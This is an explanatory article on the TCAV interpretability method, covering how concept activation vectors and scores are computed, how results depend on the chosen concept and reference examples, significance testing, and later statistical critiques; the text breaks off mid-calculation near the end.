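# How TCAV results depend on the concept examples, and what it takes to define concepts for text, tabular and audio models

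## How TCAV tests a model for a concept

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) tests whether a trained neural network's predictions respond to a concept that people can name, such as "striped" or "female". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, using image classifiers, and researchers have since applied it to models that read text and tables. Many other explanation techniques produce saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. A saliency map can show that a "zebra" prediction depends on the animal's flank, but not whether the stripes, the fur or the outline mattered.

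In TCAV the analyst defines a concept by collecting examples of it. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", the result is a number between 0 and 1, the share of zebra photographs for which shifting the network's internal activations slightly towards "striped" would raise its output for "zebra". The analyst does not have to retrain the network, and the concept does not have to be one of the labels the network learned. But "striped" has no definition apart from the examples, so two analysts with different sets of striped pictures are, strictly speaking, testing for different concepts and may get different scores from the same network.

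### Layers, activations and gradients

An image classifier passes a photograph, as a grid of pixel values, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the output of the layer before it. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The higher the zebra logit is relative to the others, the more probability the network assigns to "zebra".

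TCAV splits the network at a single layer $l$ that the analyst picks. The lower part, $f_l$, maps an input $x$ to the activations $f_l(x)$, and the upper part, $h_{l,k}$, maps those activations to the logit for class $k$.

A layer's activations can serve as coordinates for an image. A layer with only two activations would place each image at a point on a plane. Real layers have far more activations, but the same geometry applies. For example, a 14-by-14 grid with 512 channels at each position has 100,352 activations, which Kim and colleagues flatten into one vector. If the layer detects stripes, pictures of striped things should tend to lie to one side of other pictures.

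TCAV also uses the gradient of the logit, $\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$. It has one entry per activation, which gives the rate at which the class's logit changes as that activation increases and the others stay fixed. With a gradient of $(1, -0.5)$, raising the first activation by 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the logit, and raising the second by 0.01 subtracts about 0.005. The gradient usually differs from one image to the next because the upper part of the network is not linear.

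### From examples to a direction

The analyst begins with concept examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and reference examples to contrast with them. Analysts usually draw the reference examples at random from a large collection of images. The dataset that supplies both sets is called the probe dataset. The sets can be small. To test whether "arms" matter to the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

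Next the analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations at layer $l$, which form two clouds of points. The concept activation vector (CAV) points from the reference cloud towards the concept cloud, and there are several ways to compute it.

The original method is to train a linear classifier to separate the concept examples from the reference examples. It finds a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, that divides the two groups as far as possible. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the concept side. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) explain in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the original software defaults to a linear support vector machine, which penalises points lying on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Logistic regression is a common alternative.

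The classifier's accuracy on examples it has not seen is a first check on whether the layer encodes the concept. Accuracy on the training examples can't show this, because with 240 pictures and 100,352 activations per picture, some hyperplane will almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if both consist of random pictures.

The other way is the difference of means, which needs no training. With $n$ concept examples $x_i$ and $N$ reference examples $z_j$,

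$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_l(x_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_l(z_j).$$

This vector runs from the mean of the reference activations to the mean of the concept activations. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of about 46 times over logistic regression. Replacing one concept example with another shifts $v$ by the difference between their activations, divided by $n$.

### From a direction to a score

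For each input $x$ of the class under study, the analyst computes the concept sensitivity, the rate at which the class's logit changes as the activations move along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v.$$

The right-hand side is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. As Li explains in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, concept sensitivity is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is more. Concept sensitivity measures how the zebra logit would change if the activations became slightly more like those of the striped examples, not how striped the photograph already is.

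The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs with positive concept sensitivity. If the class has $m$ inputs $u_1, \dots, u_m$, then

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the concept sensitivity of $u_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

A score of 0.8 for "striped" and "zebra" means that for 80% of the zebra photographs, a small step along the striped CAV raises the zebra logit. A score near 1 means that the step mostly raises the logit, a score near 0 means that it mostly lowers it, and a score around 0.5 means that the effect has no consistent direction.

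The count uses only signs, so an input with a concept sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one with a sensitivity of 10. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) add in *α-TCAV* that a sensitivity of zero counts as not positive. A class whose logit does not respond to the concept could therefore score 0, the same as a class whose logit the concept lowers on every input. Kim and colleagues knew that the score discards magnitude and mentioned that other metrics were possible, but they preferred the sign count because it is easy to interpret.

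The sign count can stay the same even when the magnitude changes a lot. Captum, an open-source library for interpreting models, has a tutorial called *TCAV Image* that tests "striped" on 50 zebra photographs at three layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. It uses the same 120 striped pictures in two runs, with a different set of 120 random pictures each time. Instead of the plain gradient, it uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. With the first random set, the score is 1.0 at all three layers. With the second, it is 0.98, 1.0 and 0.98, so at most one photograph changed sign at each layer. At the middle layer, the score stayed at 1.0 but the accompanying measure of magnitude fell from 2.20 to 1.08.

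### One concept against another

A relative CAV uses examples of a second concept as the reference examples, instead of random ones. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair. The CAVs of related concepts like these often point in similar directions, and contrasting the concepts directly brings out the difference. With more than two concepts, the reference examples for each concept come from all the others, so the CAV for "striped" contrasts striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones together. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including the zebra ones.

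A relative score answers a narrower question than an ordinary score, and it is easy to misread. The difference of means shows why. Let $\mu_C$ and $\mu_D$ be the mean activations for striped and dotted pictures, and $\mu_R$ the mean for random pictures. Then

$$\mu_C - \mu_D = (\mu_C - \mu_R) - (\mu_D - \mu_R),$$

so the relative CAV is the ordinary striped CAV minus the ordinary dotted CAV, and the relative concept sensitivity is the striped sensitivity minus the dotted one. Suppose that a step towards stripes changes a logit at a rate of $-0.1$ and a step towards dots at a rate of $-0.4$. The relative sensitivity is $+0.3$, which counts as a positive sign for "striped" even though stripes push the logit down. A high relative score therefore shows that the class favours stripes over dots. It does not show that the class favours stripes.

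### Testing a score against chance

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, including two sets of random pictures, and the resulting score may happen to be high. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, keeping the concept examples and drawing a new set of reference examples for each run. The average of the resulting scores is the multi-run TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average differs from 0.5 by more than the scatter between runs would explain. For $r$ runs with average score $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

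$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{r}}.$$

The TCAV paper also applies a Bonferroni correction, which allows for multiple tests by lowering the significance threshold, here by half (for example, from 0.05 to 0.025). The paper reports only CAVs that passed the test. In one GoogLeNet layer, the test removed CAVs for "dotted" that had given high scores for zebras.

Random CAVs score 0.5 on average because it is arbitrary which of the two random sets serves as the concept. Swapping the sets reverses the CAV, which turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, so the scores balance out over many random pairs. This holds as long as no concept sensitivity is exactly zero. If a fifth of the inputs have zero sensitivity, the average for random CAVs drops to 0.4, and a test against 0.5 uses the wrong baseline.

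A later variant avoids the problem by measuring the baseline. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) train 30 CAVs per concept, each with a different random reference set, and train random CAVs from pairs of random sets. They compare the two groups of scores with Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variances, and require a p-value below 0.01. They call the average score of the random CAVs the null and interpret every other score relative to it. In their experiments, the null was often very close to 0.5. Li's textbook chapter describes the same comparison and recommends at least ten random sets. Google's model-inspection tool, LIT, also uses this comparison. In PAIR's LIT tutorial *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a run on mentions of music in a sentiment classifier was not statistically significant because its effect did not differ from that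 of randomly sampled datapoints.

Implementations differ in how they produce the random scores and in how many runs they use. In the Captum tutorial, the "random" scores in the striped comparison come from the same classifiers as the striped scores, so each pair of scores sums to 1 (0.98 and 0.02, for example). Comparing the two groups therefore amounts to testing the striped scores against 0.5, but with a $t$ value larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ because every run counts twice. The usage example for Kim and colleagues' own software package sets the number of random experiments to 2.

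With enough runs, a concept can pass the test even if its average score is barely above 0.5. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1 between them, an average score of 0.52 gives a $t$ of about 4.5, which is highly significant. With ten runs, the same average gives a $t$ of about 0.6. A more important limitation is that every run uses the same concept examples, so the test can show that a score is stable when the references change, but not that another set of striped pictures would have given a similar score.

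### A worked example

An example with a two-activation layer shows how the concept examples change the result. The reference examples have mean activations of $(1.0, 1.0)$. One analyst collects striped fabrics, whose mean is $(1.6, 1.8)$, and the difference of means gives the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$. Another collects striped animals, whose mean is $(1.8, 1.6)$, and gets $(0.8, 0.6)$. A third collects striped road signs, whose mean is $(1.28, 1.96)$, and gets $(0.28, 0.96)$. All three CAVs have length 1. The table gives the concept sensitivity of each of the class's five inputs under each CAV.

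| Gradient of the input | Fabrics: (0.6, 0.8) | Animals: (0.8, 0.6) | Road signs: (0.28, 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.68 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.28 |
| TCAV score | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The fabric and animal CAVs point in nearly the same direction. The angle between them is about 16 degrees, and their cosine similarity is 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. The score still falls from 0.8 to 0.6, because the input with gradient $(-1, 1)$ goes from positive to negative. That gradient is at right angles to the direction exactly halfway between the two CAVs, so a small rotation past that direction changes the input's sign. The first two inputs would stay positive under much larger rotations. How far a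 score moves depends on both how far the CAV turns and how many inputs have gradients nearly at right angles to it.

The animal and road-sign CAVs give the same score but opposite results for two of the five inputs, so equal scores don't prove that two example sets captured the same thing. The road signs have the highest mean sensitivity of the three sets but a lower score than the fabrics.

Each change of sign moves the score by 0.2 with five inputs, but by only 0.02 with fifty. But if many inputs of a class have similar gradients, they tend to change sign together, and the score can still jump.

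### The choices behind a score

A TCAV score depends on at least six choices, and only some of them have to do with the concept:

- The concept examples, which set one end of the arrow. The significance test holds them fixed.
- The reference examples, which set the other end. *Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) warns that CAVs can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary distribution of the non-concept inputs. When Nicolson and colleagues studied a skin-cancer classifier, random images gave poor CAVs for medical concepts, with accuracies of 50–65%. Images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised this to 60–75%, but they also changed the contrast that the CAV expresses. Even with a fixed source of references, each new random draw gives a slightly different CAV.
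- The layer. On a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although classifiers could detect the shape with over 93% accuracy at both.
- The estimator, meaning the support vector machine, logistic regression or difference of means, since these can give different directions from the same activations.
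- The inputs tested. If 50 zebra photographs are a random sample and the CAV is fixed, a score of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06 from the choice of photographs alone.
- The trained model, the one source of variation that TCAV exists to detect. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures with captions written into them, making the captions less reliable from one network to the next. For the class "cucumber", the score of the image concept rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions.

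## The case for letting the analyst choose any examples

Kim and colleagues deliberately let the analyst choose the concept examples. An explanation limited to the labels a network was trained on could not address many of the questions people have about the network. Inception V3, a widely used image classifier, had no labels for gender or race, but they could still test how much each mattered to its classifications. The concept examples can also come from outside the training data.

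They also argued that the analyst needs little knowledge of machine learning and few pictures. The guide to their software says that a gender concept takes "a couple of examples of female, and something not female". According to Li, this makes the method especially useful to domain experts, who can build a more specific set to answer a more specific question. An eye doctor, for instance, could collect pictures of one kind of lesion.

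Li supports letting analysts choose any examples, but advises them to pick distinct, well-defined concepts and use more than 50 images per set. Li also warns that an abstract concept such as "happiness" needs more data than a concrete one.

### What the original experiments found

Some of the original results on GoogLeNet and Inception V3 confirmed earlier researchers' suspicions of bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a racial concept was relevant to the class "ping-pong ball".

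The "dumbbell" test is the main evidence that a small set of examples can be enough. Earlier work with DeepDream, a technique that alters a picture to strengthen a network's response, produced dumbbells with an arm attached. Kim and colleagues' TCAV results agreed with this. Using only 30 pictures per concept, they found that "arms" mattered more to the dumbbell class than the other concepts did. But arms are concrete and easy to photograph, and the result came from one set of 30 pictures.

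In the zebra test, "striped" was always the most important concept once the significance test had removed the high-scoring "dotted" CAVs. In an example in Li's chapter, with 50 images per set and ten random sets, "striped" and "zigzagged" passed the significance test and "dotted" did not. These results match what people know about zebras, but nobody had independently measured what the networks used.

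Kim and colleagues built such a measure for the experiment with captions. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, using a different noise level for each network. At a noise level of 0, the caption always matched the picture. At 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word instead, such as "rabbit". They then tested the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions, where a network should do badly if it had relied on the captions and well if it had relied on the rest of the image.

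Kim and colleagues used ordinary pictures of the class as examples of the image concept. For the caption concept, they kept the written word and randomly shuffled all the other pixels. For cabs, both the accuracy test and the TCAV scores indicated that all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption. For cucumbers, the networks differed in how much they relied on each, and the TCAV scores followed the accuracy results.

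This comparison is the strongest evidence in the paper because it does not depend on anyone's intuition about what a network should use. It is also a favourable case, because shuffling the pixels gave Kim and colleagues caption examples that contained almost nothing but the caption. A picture of a striped shirt also contains folds, a collar and often a person, which an analyst cannot remove by shuffling pixels.

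Kim and colleagues used the same dataset to test saliency maps. They showed 50 people maps for the cab, zebra and cucumber pictures and asked how important the image and the caption were to the model. Participants correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the argument for explaining models in terms of concepts. But the participants saw only saliency maps, so the experiment did not measure how well people read TCAV scores or how well non-experts choose concept examples.

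The medical test comes closest to the intended use. The model graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, the concepts doctors associate with that level scored high, and an unrelated concept scored low. At level 1, a type of aneurysm scored fairly high, even though doctors associate it with a higher level. The model also often graded level 1 cases as level 2, where these aneurysms are more common. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1.

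The doctor could interpret the disagreement because TCAV described it in terms she already used. Her interpretation still assumes that the CAV represented aneurysms. If the photographs with aneurysms also tended to show other signs of moderate disease, the CAV could have represented those signs instead.

### Three checks on a CAV

Kim and colleagues used three checks on whether a CAV matches its intended concept. The first was the linear classifier's accuracy on a held-out test set one third the size of the training set. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the higher layers. This fits earlier findings that lower layers detect simple features such as edges and higher layers combine them into objects.

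For the second check, the analyst sorts pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV, then looks at those at the top and bottom of the ranking. For example, Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of chief executives by similarity to "suit" and pictures of doctors by similarity to "lab coat".

The third check, activation maximisation, creates a new picture. An algorithm adjusts the pixels step by step to bring the activations closer to the direction of the CAV, which exaggerates whatever the CAV represents. Kim and colleagues did this for CAVs in each GoogLeNet layer they studied. They concluded from their experiments that CAVs correspond to their intended concepts.

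Only the first check produces a number. The other two require a person to look at the pictures and decide whether they show the concept.

### What the significance test guards against

The significance test guards against directions that affect the class no more consistently than a random CAV would. But every run uses the same concept examples, so two reasonable concept sets can both pass the test and still give different results.

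Suppose that one set of striped pictures averages 0.62 over 500 runs and another averages 0.41, both with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. Testing each average against 0.5 gives

$$t_1 = \frac{0.62 - 0.5}{0.05/\sqrt{500}} \approx 54, \qquad t_2 = \frac{0.41 - 0.5}{0.05/\sqrt{500}} \approx -40.$$

Both results are highly statistically significant, but in opposite directions. An analyst who collected only the first set of examples would confidently report that stripes raise the logit for most inputs.

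Adding reference examples does not solve this. Under Wenkmann and Garreau's assumptions, the CAV converges to a limiting direction as the number of references grows and the concept examples stay fixed. That direction depends on the concept examples, so different sets can lead to different directions. Schnoor and colleagues treat both the references and the concept examples as random draws. Their approach accounts for random variation in sampling striped pictures from one source, but not for the choice between fabrics and animals as that source.

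TCAV's t-test may also fail to reject concepts that are unrelated to the class. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) applied TCAV to pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated: textures with great white sharks, and colours with aprons. The effect was significant at every layer tested.

They proposed a permutation test instead. It shuffles the labels that mark which of a CAV's training pictures show the concept, then trains a new CAV on the shuffled labels. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real CAV's score. More shuffles make this p-value more precise without pushing it towards zero, whereas more runs in a t-test can make a tiny effect significant.

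Pfau and colleagues also measured sensitivity by taking a step along the CAV and recording the change in the class's probability, instead of using the gradient. The table shows how often texture had a significant effect on the shark class under each combination, before any correction for multiple tests.

| Test | TCAV's sensitivity measure | Pfau and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
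| Comparison with random vectors | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

After the correction, the permutation test with the new measure found no significant effects for either pair, while TCAV still found them at every layer. Pfau and colleagues call these effects false positives, but they acknowledge that they had no ground truth. GoogLeNet may respond to some textures when it classifies sharks. But a test that finds an effect at every layer cannot help an analyst tell relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. Kim and colleagues' test did reject "dotted" for zebras, so the outcome may depend on how researchers build the random CAVs and how many runs they use.

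The permutation test shuffles labels on the same pictures, so it does not compare concept sets either. Pfau and colleagues note that an analyst could define a colour with plain patches or with coloured objects. They recommend the set whose shuffled-label CAVs give the least variable scores, since this makes a real effect easier to detect. This is a statistical reason to prefer one set, but it does not show that patches and objects would give the same answer.

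### When accuracy comes from something else

Held-out accuracy does not fill this gap, even though it tests the concept examples directly. A classifier can do well by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, if most pictures of boats contain water and most of the reference pictures do not, a classifier that detects water will separate the two sets accurately.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested an extreme case of this using ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 object concepts such as "horse" and "car". For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then searched for pictures without the object that this classifier wrongly labelled as containing it. They trained a second classifier using 50 of these pictures in place of the concept examples, so the concept examples for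 the second "horse" classifier included no horses.

The ordinary classifiers averaged 81% accuracy on held-out pictures, and the second group averaged 74%. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together.

Part of this similarity follows from the design, because the mistakes were pictures that already scored high on the first CAV. Some of the mistakes may also share more than background with the concept. A cow mistaken for a horse, for example, has four legs and a coat. The experiment therefore does not show that most of what an ordinary CAV captures is irrelevant. But because an accuracy of 74% is possible without any examples of the concept, a similar figure from an ordinary classifier is weak evidence that its CAV represents the concept the analyst intended.

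In principle, TCAV has a second safeguard. As *ICON decomposition* (2026) explains, the score depends on the model's gradient, so a concept that the model does not use should receive a low importance score even if a classifier can detect it. This safeguard fails when the CAV mixes two concepts. Suppose that the CAV for "boat" is

$$v = 0.8\,u_{\text{boat}} + 0.6\,u_{\text{water}},$$

where $u_{\text{boat}}$ and $u_{\text{water}}$ are directions for the two features. The concept sensitivity is then 0.8 times the sensitivity to boats plus 0.6 times the sensitivity to water. If the class does not respond to boats at all and has a sensitivity of 0.5 to water, the result is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. This counts as a positive sign for "boat", although the whole effect comes from water. The significance test would not remove it, because the class really does respond to this direction.

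### Inspecting and refining the examples

A defender of free choice can reply that the analyst can look at what the CAV responds to, replace the misleading examples and run the test again. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues partly support this reply, because they used visual checks to find problems that accuracy scores had not revealed. When they sorted pictures by similarity to the "car" CAV, the top results were scenes with roads, plants and buildings. Activation maximisation showed water around boats, and grass or hay around horses.

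An analyst who sees roads in the "car" results can add cars photographed indoors to the concept examples and empty roads to the reference examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried removing the part of the "car" CAV that it shared with the CAV trained on mistakes, which made roads and plants much less prominent in the generated picture.

Ordinary concept examples can produce sensible scores despite these problems. When the same researchers tested "dog" on all 1,000 of ResNet50's classes, a step towards "dog" raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time. For most other classes, the figure was close to 50%. The CAV may have included some background, but it still separated dog breeds from most other classes.

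The first weakness of this reply is that inspection depends on the analyst's willingness to find a fault. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because researchers closely examine the directions that an algorithm discovers without labels but rarely question a CAV they trained on their own examples. An analyst who expects to see cars, for example, may not notice the roads.

Repeated refinement can also undermine the significance test. If an analyst tries five concept sets for an irrelevant concept, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. The usual correction adjusts for the number of concepts tested, but not for the sets the analyst discarded. The analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the examples before looking at any TCAV scores, using only the sorted pictures, the generated pictures and the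 held-out accuracy.

Refinement works best when the analyst can recognise a mistake, such as roads in a set meant to show cars. It helps less when two sets are both reasonable. One analyst could remove every distraction from a set of striped fabrics, and another could do the same with striped animals. Both sets would then be good examples of "striped", so neither analyst would have a reason to switch to the other's set if the scores differed.

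## The case that unstable scores are sampling noise

Two analysts who use the same striped pictures may still get different TCAV scores for "striped" because they drew different random pictures as references. Different scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the analysts tested for different concepts. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that two such runs can lead people to different conclusions about the same model. For example, a score of 0.7 in one run suggests that the concept raises the logit, while 0.5 in the next suggests no consistent effect.

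On the statistical view, much of TCAV's instability is sampling noise, which an analyst can measure and reduce without changing the concept. Two works from 2026 develop this view. In a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how quickly a CAV stabilizes as the analyst adds reference examples. Schnoor and colleagues proposed a less noisy way to turn a CAV into a score. They agree that counting signs is TCAV's weak point, but they give opposite advice on how to allocate a limited number of examples.

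### How quickly a CAV settles

Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept examples fixed and draw $N$ reference examples at random. To measure the resulting noise, they repeat the draw many times, compute the variance of each entry of the CAV across the draws, and call the sum of these variances the variability of the CAV.

For the difference of means, the calculation is short. The mean of the concept examples never changes, so all the variation comes from the mean of the references:

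$$\text{Var}(v_N) = \frac{1}{N}\,\text{tr}(\Sigma_R).$$

Here $\text{tr}(\Sigma_R)$ is the sum of the variances of the individual activations across the source of references. Using ten times as many references reduces the variability to exactly a tenth, at any $N$.

Logistic regression has no such formula, because an algorithm finds the CAV by optimisation. The main theorem covers this case. As $N$ grows,

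$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

In words, the CAVs from different draws scatter around a limiting vector $v_\infty$ in a bell-shaped cloud. The width of the cloud shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ (given one further technical condition). The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The reference activations surround the mean of the concept examples, so that some share of them lies beyond that mean in every direction.
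- The classifier's intercept falls at a steady rate that offsets the growing imbalance between the two sets.
- The CAV converges to some limiting vector. Wenkmann and Garreau call this their central assumption, and the theorem adds the speed of the convergence and the shape of the scatter.
- Extreme activations are rare. This holds if the activations are bounded or normally distributed.

The proof also shows what the limiting vector depends on. Suppose that each reference activation $z$ gets a weight of $e^{v_\infty \cdot z}$, so that references lying further along the CAV count for more. The weighted mean of the references is then

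$$\bar{x} - \frac{\lambda}{n} v_\infty,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $n$ concept examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the CAV short. If the penalty is weak, $v_\infty$ is the vector that reweights the references until their mean matches the concept mean.

This equation uses only the mean and number of the concept examples. Two sets of 50 striped pictures with the same mean activations therefore lead to the same limiting CAV, however different the pictures look.

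Like the variance of a CAV, the variance of an input's concept sensitivity falls as $1/N$, because the input's gradient does not depend on which examples are drawn.

### The fall in practice

Wenkmann and Garreau tested this with between 10 and 300 references. For each number of references, they computed 50 CAVs, drawing the references for each CAV with replacement from a pool that ranged from 1,000 examples for images to 50,000 for text. They measured the variability of the 50 CAVs and repeated the procedure ten times.

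Most of their image results come from ResNet-50 with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", and three other image classifiers behaved similarly. They also tested a small network that predicts income from census data, with sex as the concept. For text, they used lists of adjectives as the concepts and tested a BERT-based sentiment classifier and SmolLM2, a small instruction-following language model. They also tested CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which combine images and text. CLIP has no class logits, so they used the similarity between a zebra photograph and the phrase "a photo of a zebra" instead. They report that variability fell roughly as $1/N$ in every model and with every way of computing the CAV.

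They summarised many of these results by fitting a curve of the form $a/N + b$. If the fall were exactly proportional to $1/N$, $b$ would be zero, and going from 30 references to 300 would remove 90% of the variability. For logistic regression at the "layer2" stage of ResNet-50, the fit is $7.71/N + 0.0999$, which gives

$$\frac{7.71}{30} + 0.0999 \approx 0.357, \qquad \frac{7.71}{300} + 0.0999 \approx 0.126.$$

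That is a drop of about 65%. For the difference of means at the same layer, the fit is $7.24/N + 0.0106$, and the variability drops by about 86%, from 0.252 to 0.035.

The same calculation for other published fits shows how much the estimator matters. By default, the original TCAV software uses a linear support vector machine trained with hinge loss.

| Fall in CAV variability from 30 to 300 references | Logistic regression | Hinge loss | Difference of means |
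|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | 65% | 15% | 86% |
| ResNet-50, layer3 | 67% | 10% | 90% |
| BERT classifier, encoder 2 | 47% | 26% | 90% |
| BERT classifier, encoder 4 | 54% | 23% | 90% |

The $1/N$ rule fits the difference of means very well and logistic regression only in part. It fits hinge loss poorly at these sample sizes. The constant $b$ need not be a permanent floor, since the theorems apply as $N$ grows without limit and the experiments stopped at 300. Wenkmann and Garreau acknowledge that some settings converge more slowly. But few analysts use thousands of references per run, so those using the default settings can't count on a tenfold increase in references to remove most of the noise.

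The theorem for hinge loss has a further problem because its objective averages the loss over all the examples. If the number of concept examples is fixed while the number of references grows, the concept examples' share of that average shrinks to zero, and the limiting objective contains only the references and the penalty. A vector that minimises this objective may be stable, but it no longer depends on the concept. The logistic regression in the main theorem avoids this because it sums the loss instead of averaging it, so the concept examples keep their weight.

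Schnoor and colleagues point out that a large imbalance also makes the classifier's accuracy hard to interpret. With 50 concept examples and 5,000 references, a classifier that labels everything "not striped" is 99% accurate.

Wenkmann and Garreau checked whether the noise could come from the optimisation instead of the sampling. When they varied the classifier's random starting point in the income model, the variability curves nearly overlapped. Using a different layer, rescaling the activations or changing the penalty moved the curves up or down but kept the downward trend. A stronger penalty made the CAVs less variable. They advise analysts to work out the number of references again for each new model or layer.

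### Why the score can stay noisy

A more stable CAV does not always give a more stable score. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off, even where the CAV kept improving. They suggest, as an intuition and not a theorem, that this happens because some inputs have a concept sensitivity at or very near zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of that sensitivity, which changes the score because the score counts only signs.

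Suppose that an input's concept sensitivity is normally distributed across draws, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that it comes out positive is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, this probability is 0.5 at every $N$. The sensitivity gets closer and closer to zero as references are added, but its sign remains a coin flip.

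If $\mu$ is small but not zero, the sign eventually settles, but this can require a large $N$. With $\mu/\sigma = 0.02$, the sensitivity is positive in 64% of draws at $N = 300$, and reaching 95% takes about 6,800 references. Over the range that Wenkmann and Garreau tested, such an input would look almost the same as one whose sign never settles.

Sign flips in these inputs do not cancel each other out, because the inputs all share the same CAV. Suppose ten of 50 zebra photographs have a mean sensitivity of zero. If their signs flipped independently, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If their gradients are so similar that their signs flip together, the score jumps by 0.2 each time, and the standard deviation is 0.1.

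The unstable inputs are those with a nonzero gradient at right angles to the limiting CAV. If an input's logit does not respond to changes in the layer's activations, its gradient is zero. Its sensitivity is then zero for every CAV, so whether it counts toward the TCAV score never changes.

Wenkmann and Garreau's published fits are more mixed than their statement that the variance of the score stayed roughly constant in most settings. For ResNet-50 at layer2 with logistic regression, the fitted variance of the score falls by about 45% between 30 and 300 references, lowering the standard deviation from 0.052 to 0.038. At encoder 4 of the BERT classifier, the variance falls by only 29%, and the standard deviation at 300 references is still about 0.15, enough to turn a score of 0.65 into 0.5.

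When the CAV is computed as a difference of means at the same BERT layer, the score's variance falls by 90%, and its standard deviation at 300 references is about 0.04. The model and the reviews are the same, so inputs near zero probably don't fully explain the plateau. With logistic regression, nearly half of the CAV's own variability also remained at this layer, which probably causes some of the remaining noise in the score.

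### Replacing the sign count

Schnoor and colleagues keep the CAV and change how the score uses it. Their method, α-TCAV, replaces each 0 or 1 with a number in between that reflects how far the concept sensitivity is from zero relative to its noise. For an input with sensitivity $S$ and standard error $\tau$, the contribution to the score is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S}{\tau}\right).$$

The class's score is the average of $p$ over its inputs. The factor $\kappa$ controls how sharply the function rises around zero, and the $\alpha$ in the method's name is $\kappa/\tau$. With a very large $\kappa$, each input's contribution is almost always close to 0 or 1, as in ordinary TCAV, and as $\kappa$ approaches zero, every contribution approaches 0.5.

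An input with a sensitivity of zero also contributes 0.5, where the original count gives it 0.

The standard error is easiest to understand for the difference of means. The sensitivity is then a difference between two averages. The analyst takes the dot product of the input's gradient with the activations of every concept example and every reference example, and subtracts the average for the references from the average for the concept examples. The standard error is the usual one for such a difference:

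$$\tau^2 = \frac{s_C^2}{n_C} + \frac{s_R^2}{n_R},$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the standard deviations of the dot products in the two sets, and $n_C$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of examples.

Suppose that the dot products for 50 striped pictures average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and those for 50 random pictures average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The sensitivity is 0.20 and the standard error is

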